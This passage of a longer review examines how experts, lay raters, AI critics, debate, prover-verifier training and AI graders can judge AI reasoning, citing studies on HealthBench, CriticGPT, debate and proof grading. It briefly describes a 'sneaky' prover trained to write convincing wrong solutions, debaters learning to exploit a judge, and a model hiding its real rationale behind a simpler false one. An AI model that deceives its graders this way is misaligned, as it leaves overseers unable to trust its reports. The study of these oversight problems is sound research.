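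Two experts independently judged whether models' answers met the criteria, and they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. This isn't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' figures, but it fits the idea that people agree more when they answer narrow questions. Each rubric's writer and reviewer had already settled which criteria to include and how much each should count, so the kappa doesn't show that experts agree on those choices. Of the experts, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. About a quarter of the criteria concern whether the outcome is helpful or harmless, so the rubrics don't judge the process alone.

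The researchers tried to check whether the rubrics favour one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good arguments for a randomly chosen side, and another group argued for the opposite side. The average scores were almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. But this test can't rule out bias in individual rubrics. If every rubric strongly favoured one side, random assignment would put the favoured side in each group about half the time, and the averages would still be nearly equal. A better test would measure the gap between the two arguments' scores within each dilemma.

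Other researchers have let lay people judge. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated the AI's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

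The word "perceived" in the study's title is important, because lay people's ratings show that the advice impressed them, and its style could be the reason. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about an earlier experiment in which American adults compared moral judgements by GPT-4 and by people (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*).

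Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed both problems in a pilot study by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match, and by including experts among the raters. Without knowing who had written what, lay people chose the AI's advice as more useful 59.6% of the time, and business students 51.3%. A small panel of ethics scholars and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time. The true figure for such experts could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the study doesn't show whether they are less likely than other raters to prefer the AI's advice. The raters also judged which advice was more useful, and someone can find advice useful without checking the reasoning behind it.

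Moral philosophers may not be especially reliable judges of dilemmas either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two cases in which someone could save five people from a runaway boxcar by killing one. In one case, the person flips a switch to divert the boxcar, and in the other they push someone into its path or drop them there through a trapdoor. The cases appeared in random order, which shouldn't affect whether either act is right.

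Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some participants read the same options described by how many people would die. People generally prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

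The order of the cases and the wording of the options affected the philosophers substantially, and no less than the other academics. Making half the participants wait 15 seconds and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they were experts on these specific issues. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed the findings about order.

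This is good evidence against treating a philosopher's verdict on a dilemma as the correct answer, but weaker evidence on whether philosophers can judge an argument. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence substantially better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers. A developer could therefore reasonably ask a philosopher whether a moral conclusion follows from its premises, without giving special weight to whether the philosopher agrees with the conclusion.

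### Competence and standing

Someone can have a claim to judge reasoning through competence, meaning they are likely to judge it correctly, or through standing, meaning they have a right to a say, usually because they must live with the result. A cardiologist may have only competence, a patient only standing, and a crowdworker who rates advice for a stranger neither.

Judges should be competent because endorsing bad reasoning harms the people who later rely on it. The man with iron-deficiency anaemia, for example, needs an examination to rule out bowel cancer. If a model learns to argue persuasively against the examination because patients dislike it and approve of such arguments, patients will be harmed. So even a developer who cares only about patients has reason to let specialists judge the medical argument.

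The best reply is that deferring to experts works only when there is a correct verdict that they are better able to find. A doctor can estimate the risk of an examination more accurately than the patient, but is no better at judging how much risk is worth accepting for peace of mind. Experts' choices on such questions also affect who is harmed. Jafari and colleagues point out that strict disclaimers may reduce over-reliance on AI but drive away people who have little other support. They argue that relying only on clinicians just determines "which group has the power to define the 'correct' response".

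The case for standing is clearest in politics. An economist may predict the effects of rent control better than most tenants can, but doesn't get extra votes. People who must live under a policy are entitled to help choose its aims, even if they choose unwisely. A chatbot used by much of the public could shift opinion on such questions, so it matters whether a small group of experts has decided which political arguments it is trained to favor.

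A defender of competence can accept all of this and still object that a right to choose aims doesn't make a bad inference valid. If tenants approve an argument because they were misled about its effects, their approval doesn't serve their aims. The approval of people with standing is therefore worth more when someone competent has checked the facts. Standing is also hard to apply in practice. The drinker's wife has a stake in the advice he receives, but her interests may conflict with his. Future tenants have a stake in rent control but can't be consulted.

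### Choosing experts, and having to satisfy non-experts

A developer who decides to rely on experts still has to choose them, often without understanding their subject. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments they give, how many other experts side with each, how third parties such as credentialing bodies rate their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

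A novice usually can't check an expert's technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman thought this could be indirect evidence of greater expertise. It is weaker evidence when the debater is an AI trained to sound convincing. The number of experts who agree can also mislead. If a hundred people repeat whatever their teacher believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion, so a developer should be careful about counting verdicts from raters who all trained in one programme.

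Goldman suggested that track records may be a novice's best evidence about which expert to trust. Only an astronomer can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on that date. A developer could check experts' past predictions about patients or court cases in much the same way. But no event will show who was right on a question of value. An ethicist can have a good record of spotting contradictions, but it's hard to see what would count as a record of correct verdicts on dilemmas.

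If the developer instead asks non-experts to approve the reasoning, this may change how the reasoner thinks. C. Thi Nguyen makes this argument about human experts in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Some of an expert's reasons make sense only to people with similar training, so experts who must justify themselves to the public may invent reasons that the public will accept. Or they may stop acting on reasons they can't explain publicly, which Nguyen considers a deeper intrusion because it makes them worse at their work. He argues that transparency does harm, but he doesn't reject it, because it also exposes corruption and bias.

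A model trained on lay approval might reach a diagnosis from a subtle pattern in the blood tests and then present a simpler, false rationale. Or it might learn to make only diagnoses that are easy to explain, which would make its answers worse. Nguyen wrote about people, so we would need experiments to find out whether models behave this way. But the argument is a reason to let specialists approve reasoning that lay people can't follow.

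### Dividing the judgement

Many arguments about what to do combine claims of fact, inferences from them, and values that determine which result is better. A developer could ask different people about each part. For the man with anaemia, the division might look like this:

| Part | Question | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How often does such anaemia come from cancer, and how often does the examination injure someone? | Specialists, or careful raters with a reliable source |
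| Inference | Do these figures support the examination, given what he wants? | People trained to evaluate arguments, with a specialist for technical steps |
| Values | How much discomfort and risk will he accept to find a cancer early? | The man himself, once he has accurate facts |

The parts aren't always easy to separate. Calling a risk "low" sounds factual but suggests it is worth taking. Choosing which facts to mention also involves a judgement about what matters, so a specialist could approve every sentence of an argument that ignores the patient's main concern. The patient, or an ethicist who knows what people often overlook, may be better at noticing the omission. Standards of inference also differ, as the calculus proof showed, so a developer may have to specify how rigorous an argument must be before asking whether it is rigorous enough.

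Raters rarely know the values of the person who will read the answer, so a model can make its advice conditional on those values. It could tell the man that the examination is the better choice if he mainly wants to avoid missing a cancer, and explain what he would risk by waiting. Specialists can then check the facts and the inference, and the man can decide whether that is his main concern.

For a political question such as rent control, economists could check the claims about housing supply, while supporters and opponents each judge whether the model has stated their own view fairly. They can do this without agreeing on the policy. The model would then earn no reward for reaching the conclusion a group prefers.

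Conditional answers can also become an excuse for not helping. *MoReBench* found that two older Claude models often offered a detached analysis and a "nuanced compromise" in their reasoning instead of concrete next steps. Claude Opus 4.1 met 32.3% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, compared with 67.6% for GPT-5. The man with anaemia has to decide whether to book the examination, and a list of considerations won't be enough if it doesn't tell him which choice follows from what he has said he wants.

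## Ways to help less expert raters judge reasoning

Developers rarely have enough specialists, even when other people share the judging. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help less expert raters judge better. They have given raters criteria written by experts, split arguments into small steps, had AI models criticise or debate an answer, and trained models to write solutions that are easier to check.

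For training, it matters most whether an aid lowers raters' miss rate. An aid that only makes raters more confident can do harm, because a developer may then trust bad verdicts more.

### Rubrics written by experts

An expert can write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain, and someone else can then check answers against it. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, uses rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the test, and physicians wrote the rubrics.

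Physicians also tested how consistently they could apply 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, marking whether each response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, usually two per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance, but not by a huge margin.

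Replacing harsh or lenient graders would barely help, since differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. The odds of physicians disagreeing more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving physicians fuller cases might therefore reduce disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

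*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 law and finance tasks and 19,356 grading criteria. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. Each criterion had to cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and include everything a grader needed to know. A second expert reviewed and edited each task. Independent experts then judged whether the criteria were valid, with 93.9% agreement.

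One criterion deducts points if "the response discusses IRC Section 355", a section of the US tax code on corporate spin-offs. The expert who wrote the criterion has already done the difficult part, deciding that the section is irrelevant to the case, so a lay rater can apply it by searching the response for the number.

Suppose that the section does apply, and the criterion asks whether the response correctly judges if the spin-off is mainly a device for distributing profits to shareholders. This criterion also covers one point and has a yes-or-no answer, but a rater needs to know tax law to apply it.

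The expert could make judging easier by writing the expected conclusion and the supporting facts into the criterion. A lay rater could then check the response against them, as with an answer key. But the rater would also mark down a response that made a good case for a different conclusion. In *SoK*, a review of how people and AI grade law answers, Nagl (2026) points out that German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Nagl found that nobody had tested automatic graders on such solutions.

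Even professionals differ when they apply criteria designed to be objective. When two experts used the PRBench rubrics to grade responses to 101 tasks, their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.589. Nagl reports that rubrics raise agreement between human raters, especially when the rubrics are specific to the task and come with examples or training. But raters still differ in how severely they grade and how they interpret the same criteria.

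Simpler marking may help less than it seems to. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between people and AI judges was about 20 points higher with yes-or-no marks than with three levels. Much of this gain could come simply from having fewer options, because random guessing scores about 50 points on the measure used when there are two equally common categories and 33 when there are three.

Only professionals and AI models applied the criteria in these HealthBench and PRBench comparisons, so they don't show how many flaws a rubric would keep lay raters from missing. A rubric should help them catch flaws that the expert foresaw but not others, which raters may be less likely to notice while working through a list. An endorsement made with a rubric combines the expert's view of what matters with the rater's reading of the answer. More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily better. In *Agreement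 Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

### Splitting an argument into steps

A rater who judges one step at a time has less to keep in mind, and a developer can send only the technical steps to a specialist. Suppose a legal argument has ten steps that each take a minute to read, and one of them requires an attorney who charges $400 an hour. Having the attorney read the whole argument would cost about $67. If the attorney reads only the technical step and a generalist who charges $50 an hour reads the other nine, the total is about $14.

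This works only if somebody knows which step needs the attorney. If the generalist has to decide, a step that looks simple but isn't may never reach the attorney.

Some flaws also don't appear in any single step. Suppose a model writes a proof that every square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. The proof covers multiples of 5, whose squares leave 0, and numbers one above or below a multiple of 5, whose squares leave 1. These calculations are all correct, but the proof omits numbers two above or below a multiple of 5, such as 2 and 3, whose squares leave 4. A rater who sees one calculation at a time would find no error, so someone also has to check whether the cases cover every number.

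A wrong choice of method can be just as hard to see. If a car travels 60 km at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h, a model might add the speeds, divide by two and give an average of 45 km/h. The arithmetic is right, but the 120 km trip takes three hours, so the average is 40 km/h.

Someone therefore still has to judge whether the steps together establish the conclusion, and this should usually be the specialist. In the legal example, five minutes of the attorney's time would raise the cost from $14 to about $47 and eliminate most of the saving.

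*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test, which split the quality of an answer into criteria rather than an argument into steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practising attorneys scored answers with a rubric or chose the better of two. Averaged across tasks, the correlation between the resulting order and the intended one was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

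The gap was smaller for individual judgements. Comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, compared with 50% by chance. The intended order came from the prompts given to Claude, so the rubrics may have covered points on which the three levels hardly differed. Still, the result suggests that people with the right expertise can lose sight of overall quality when they score it piece by piece. A comparison doesn't replace an endorsement, though, because the better of two arguments may still be unsound.

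Developers who split an argument also have to decide how to treat errors that follow from earlier ones. Suppose a model makes a mistake in line 2 and reasons correctly from it for eight more lines. A rater who compares each line with a reference solution may mark all nine as wrong, while one who takes the earlier lines as given will mark only line 2. According to Nagl, German examination law treats penalising follow-on errors as unfair double counting. PRM800K's raters avoided the problem by stopping at the first mistake.

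Splitting an argument into steps and giving each rater one step should help raters miss fewer flaws within a step, but it can create false confidence in the whole argument. Ten approved steps look like a thorough check even if nobody has read the argument from start to finish. Each rater has endorsed only one step, and whoever designed the task has assumed that the steps add up to a sound argument.

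### AI critiques

Another option is to have a model show raters where to look. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to find problems in computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a reward model and then CriticGPT.

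CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the errors were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted.

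Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques and missed fewer problems than those who worked alone. They also reported more trivial or imaginary problems, though fewer than CriticGPT produced on its own.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". They left out the search step that normally picks the best of several critiques. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed there was a problem and lowered the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

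The 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, while the 6% comes from a check without that selection, so we can't conclude that critiques helped people find four times as many flaws. Contractors may also have lowered some ratings because a false critique sounded convincing. The researchers didn't test bugs spread over many lines, which are much like the flaws that raters miss when they judge steps separately. They also didn't test whether training on the improved ratings would produce a better model.

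Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used AI models in every role. One model answered a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its answer, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the judge endorsed wrong answers less often when the critic was added, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message rather than from later rebuttals.

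In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and didn't help. The judges also checked less themselves when they had a critic. In one combination, they had verified the answer themselves in 67% to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

Human raters may behave differently, but they too must either check the critic's objection or decide whether to trust it. If they check it, the endorsement is still their own, although the critic has influenced where they looked. If they can't check it, the developer is mostly collecting the critic's judgement, even if it thinks it is collecting theirs.

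### Debate

In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and others proposed the method in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't find an error alone might recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

Parrish and others (2022) found that short debates did not help human judges answer reading-comprehension questions more accurately. But Michael and others (2023) and Khan and others (2024) later found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. Both studies used questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges couldn't. Khan's team also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

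Debaters in such studies could use verified quotations from the story, so some of the benefit probably came from showing judges evidence they hadn't seen. When Kenton and others (2024) tested weaker AI judges that had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently improve on the judges' own answers.

Newer studies have tested debate on factual claims that people already have beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges reached 70.1% accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19 after a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 non-experts for experiments on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies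 of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Aid | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser, assigned either the true or the false statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the last two rows are statistically significant. But people who judged a debate alone were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options, which isn't much better than guessing. Their final accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher than that of people with a single adviser, but with only about 100 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Discussing the debate in a group didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

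Carro and colleagues also asked people after the debate how confident they were in their answers. Answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all answers. A developer could therefore discard the less confident verdicts, though about a quarter of the confident answers were still wrong.

Explanations by a single AI did help the students in Cohen's LSAT study, but those students could check the explanations against the question. Carro's participants had no source text to check the adviser's claims against. A second debater can partly make up for a missing source text by disputing false claims, but the judge still has to decide which debater to believe.

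The debaters in Carro's study had not been trained to persuade these judges, and such training could change the results. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies with mixed results. Wells and others found that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others found less reward hacking with debate than with a standard form of AI feedback.

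After a debate, the rater endorses one of two cases prepared by models. Debate can help the rater catch a flaw if one debater finds it and explains it in terms the rater can follow. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they may share a blind spot, in which case neither will point out the flaw to the rater.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

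Training alternated between the two models:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for solutions that were wrong but convinced the verifier.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and started another round, so that the verifier could learn from the tricks that had fooled it.

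The table uses invented scores for four solutions to show how the reward worked. The researchers subtracted the average from the verifier's scores, so a positive score means a solution was more convincing than average.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1 | −1 | +1 |
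| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing gets the same penalty as a wrong one. This strongly encourages clear writing, but some correct solutions earn nothing. Training worked less well with a reward that put correctness first.

The researchers then tested whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each saw a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

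When the prover was trained only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. When it was trained with the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster as training progressed. By the end, they could check them about as well as solutions from the model before training, even though the prover had become much better at mathematics. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

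Because the test included incorrect solutions, the improvement doesn't simply mean that people approved more solutions. But overall accuracy combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show how much the miss rate fell.

People may have become worse at catching deliberately misleading solutions. In an earlier pilot study, ten contractors judged solutions from the sneaky prover, and their accuracy fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could be part of the reason. But the flaws also became subtler. When GPT-4 rated small portions of these solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low. The errors were now concentrated in a few places, and the rest of each solution was sound. A rater who checks every portion might still find them, but one who samples a few or forms a general impression probably won't.

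The size of the verifier also matters. The method worked when the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. With a verifier a tenth of that size, training became unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were difficult to read.

No human approved individual solutions during this training. It used an answer key to check whether a solution was correct and the small verifier to judge how convincing it was. The contractors' results are therefore evidence that the verifier was a reasonable stand-in for hurried people checking school mathematics. For a legal or medical argument without a known answer, a developer would have no answer key and little reason to expect a small model's judgments of clarity to match a person's.

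Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a developer might avoid some of the accuracy loss by letting one model reason freely and training another to turn that reasoning into a readable justification. Raters would judge only the justification, so the first model's private chain of thought could stay as hard to read as the problem required. Raters could check whether the justification supports the answer, but they wouldn't learn how the first model had reached that answer.

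## Handing the judgement to AI graders and proof checkers

Even with these aids, a person has to give the verdict. A developer who can't find enough capable people can instead use an AI grader or, for some arguments, a formal proof checker.

AI graders are attractive partly because they are cheap. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports that grading one proof cost about $0.0016 with a model that anyone can download and $0.162 with Claude Opus 4.7. At those prices, grading all 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run would cost about $8,500 with the downloadable model or $860,000 with Opus. At the $2 an item paid to LSR-Ben's annotators, it would cost more than $10 million.

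### How experts' marks become a reward

When developers use an AI grader as a reward model, they usually have experts mark a sample of outputs for it to imitate. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how they did this at DeepSeek-AI for mathematical proofs:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof, and had a model write proofs for them.
2. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a severe gap got 0.
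3. The team trained a second model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict the experts' score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.
4. The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training the model that wrote the proofs.

The verifier could earn this reward in full even when its criticisms were wrong. For example, if a proof assumes what it sets out to prove and the experts give it 0, a verifier that also gives it 0 gets the full reward, even if it bases that score on an arithmetic slip that isn't there. The team therefore had experts score the verifier's criticisms as well, trained another grader on those scores, and multiplied that grader's score into the verifier's reward. The average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the new grader itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

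The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work, because it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The proof's score made up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment made up 24%. If a proof deserved 0, the model could still earn 0.24 for an accurate self-assessment, but it earned nothing if it rated the proof as perfect.

Experts graded the final model's best proofs, which took a lot of computing to find. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that a reward learned from experts' marks can produce proofs that experts accept, at least in competition mathematics.

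It is less clear whose standards the reward reflected. DeepSeek-AI wrote the rubric, which says that citing a paper doesn't remove the need to prove the cited result. This makes sense in a competition, where a model could otherwise cite the theorem it has to prove. But research mathematicians cite one another's results all the time, and a model trained on this rubric isn't rewarded for learning when that is acceptable.

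The experts' role also shrank during training, and in the last two rounds automatic labels entirely replaced the experts' labels. The verifier examined each proof several times, and other runs checked whether the faults it reported were real. If no attempt found a real fault, the proof was labelled 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

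Repeated checks work well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it has a 20% chance of catching a flaw per attempt, 20 independent attempts will all miss it only about 1% of the time. But if it never detects a certain kind of flaw, more attempts won't help, and the wrong label will train the next verifier to accept that flaw too. The proof-writing model started each round as a copy of the verifier, so the two probably missed many of the same flaws.

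### How closely graders match experts

AI graders match experts much better on answers than on proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check final answers to olympiad problems against an answer key, and it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800. Their ProofAutoGrader uses the same model to grade whole proofs, with a reference solution and marking guidelines. Across 170 internal Google models, its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.87.

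That correlation uses each model's average score over 30 problems, so much of the error on individual proofs cancels out. If the grader is typically wrong by 2 points out of 7 on one proof, and its errors are independent, the average over 30 proofs will typically be wrong by about 0.4 points. This may be accurate enough to rank models, but training rewards each proof on its own score.

When five AI models graded proofs one at a time, they did far worse. They sorted 1,000 solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect, and matched the human graders on only 44% to 54% of them. Random guessing would match about 25%. The task was also harder because the models had no reference solution or guidelines. Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human graders, since it sometimes misses high-level logical errors and marks down unusual but correct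 solutions.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on university-level proofs. First, 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading five models' solutions to 272 problems. Each expert graded only problems from fields in which they had published. They passed 67.7% of the solutions. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs. The table shows results for three of these judges, and its last column is calculated from the other figures.

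| Judge | Proofs it passed | Flawed proofs it passed | Share of its passes that were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 27% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the most reliable of the seven, but its miss rate of 38% is high for a judge whose verdicts might serve as a reward. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', partly because its errors offset each other. It passed many flawed proofs but also failed 12.3% of the sound ones. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

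The judges' standards also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 points higher than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 points lower than the experts did, because they penalized proofs for skipping routine steps that the experts let pass. A model trained on such scores could learn to write careless proofs in combinatorics and needlessly long ones in complex analysis.

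Giving a judge stricter instructions made little difference. The correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' was 0.69 with the experts' rubric and 0.67 with one that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the model's own standard of rigour largely overrides the rubric. Correlation is a poor test of this, because it wouldn't change if the judge lowered every score by the same amount. But average scores also fell only slightly under the stricter rubric, for instance from 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs. So even when a developer writes a careful rubric, the scores may still largely reflect the grader's standard instead of the developer's.

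Grayzel's August 2026 study shows how misleading a raw agreement rate can be. It used proofs from Google's collection and gave every judge a reference solution. On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheap model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdict 87.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time. But the humans had failed most of these proofs, so a program that failed every proof without reading it would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.68 for Opus and 0 for the program that failed everything.

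Grayzel also combined three cheap judges on all 1,000 proofs. When all three had to pass a proof, the panel rejected 22% of the proofs that humans had passed, and humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs it passed. With a majority vote, the panel rejected only 9% of the proofs that humans had passed, but humans had failed about a quarter of the proofs it passed. These figures imply that the panel passed about 7% of the proofs humans had failed when the vote had to be unanimous, and about 16% with a majority vote. Both rates are much lower than in QEDBench, probably in part because the judges could compare each proof with a correct one. Grayzel doesn't claim that the result would hold without a reference solution, and warns that "agreement is not verification".

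### Polish, and the wrong question

AI graders, like people, can overrate polished work. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofGrader, a system that gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and takes the median of five scores. Its scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers examined 50 of its larger errors and found that it gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps.

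ProofGrader gave too little credit about as often as too much, for example by deducting marks twice for one flaw, so polished writing is only part of the problem. In QEDBench, two of the weaker judges gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only about 0.16, and GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

The marking scheme and reference solution were more important. Without them, a single run of o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, but with both, this bias almost disappeared. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues used a different marking scheme, so ProofGrader agreed with the experts partly because it used the same scheme as they did. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written these schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. Some of the apparent agreement with the experts may therefore be agreement with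 a scheme that another model wrote.

A developer can also get poor verdicts from a capable grader by asking the wrong question. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied how 20 models explained why a set of rules had denied someone's request. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. The model's explanation was true but mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been turned down again.

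Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of such explanations as correct. If we picked one explanation that could help the applicant and one that couldn't, the judges would favour the helpful one on correctness only 56% to 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. Most of the explanations gave a true reason and left out others, so polished writing doesn't explain this. When Arunkumar V instead asked the judges whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, the best judge favoured the helpful explanation 97% of the time and the weakest 67%.

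A developer who asks a grader whether reasoning is correct may therefore endorse a lot of reasoning that is true but incomplete. Asking about consequences can help, but only if the grader is strong enough. Arunkumar V could tell which graders were strong enough because the rules were written as code, so a program could work out exactly which explanations would help.

### Proofs that a program can check

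For mathematics, a developer can use Lean instead of relying on a grader's opinion of each step. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check them. Lean requires an argument for every case, so it would reject the last section's faulty proof about square numbers.

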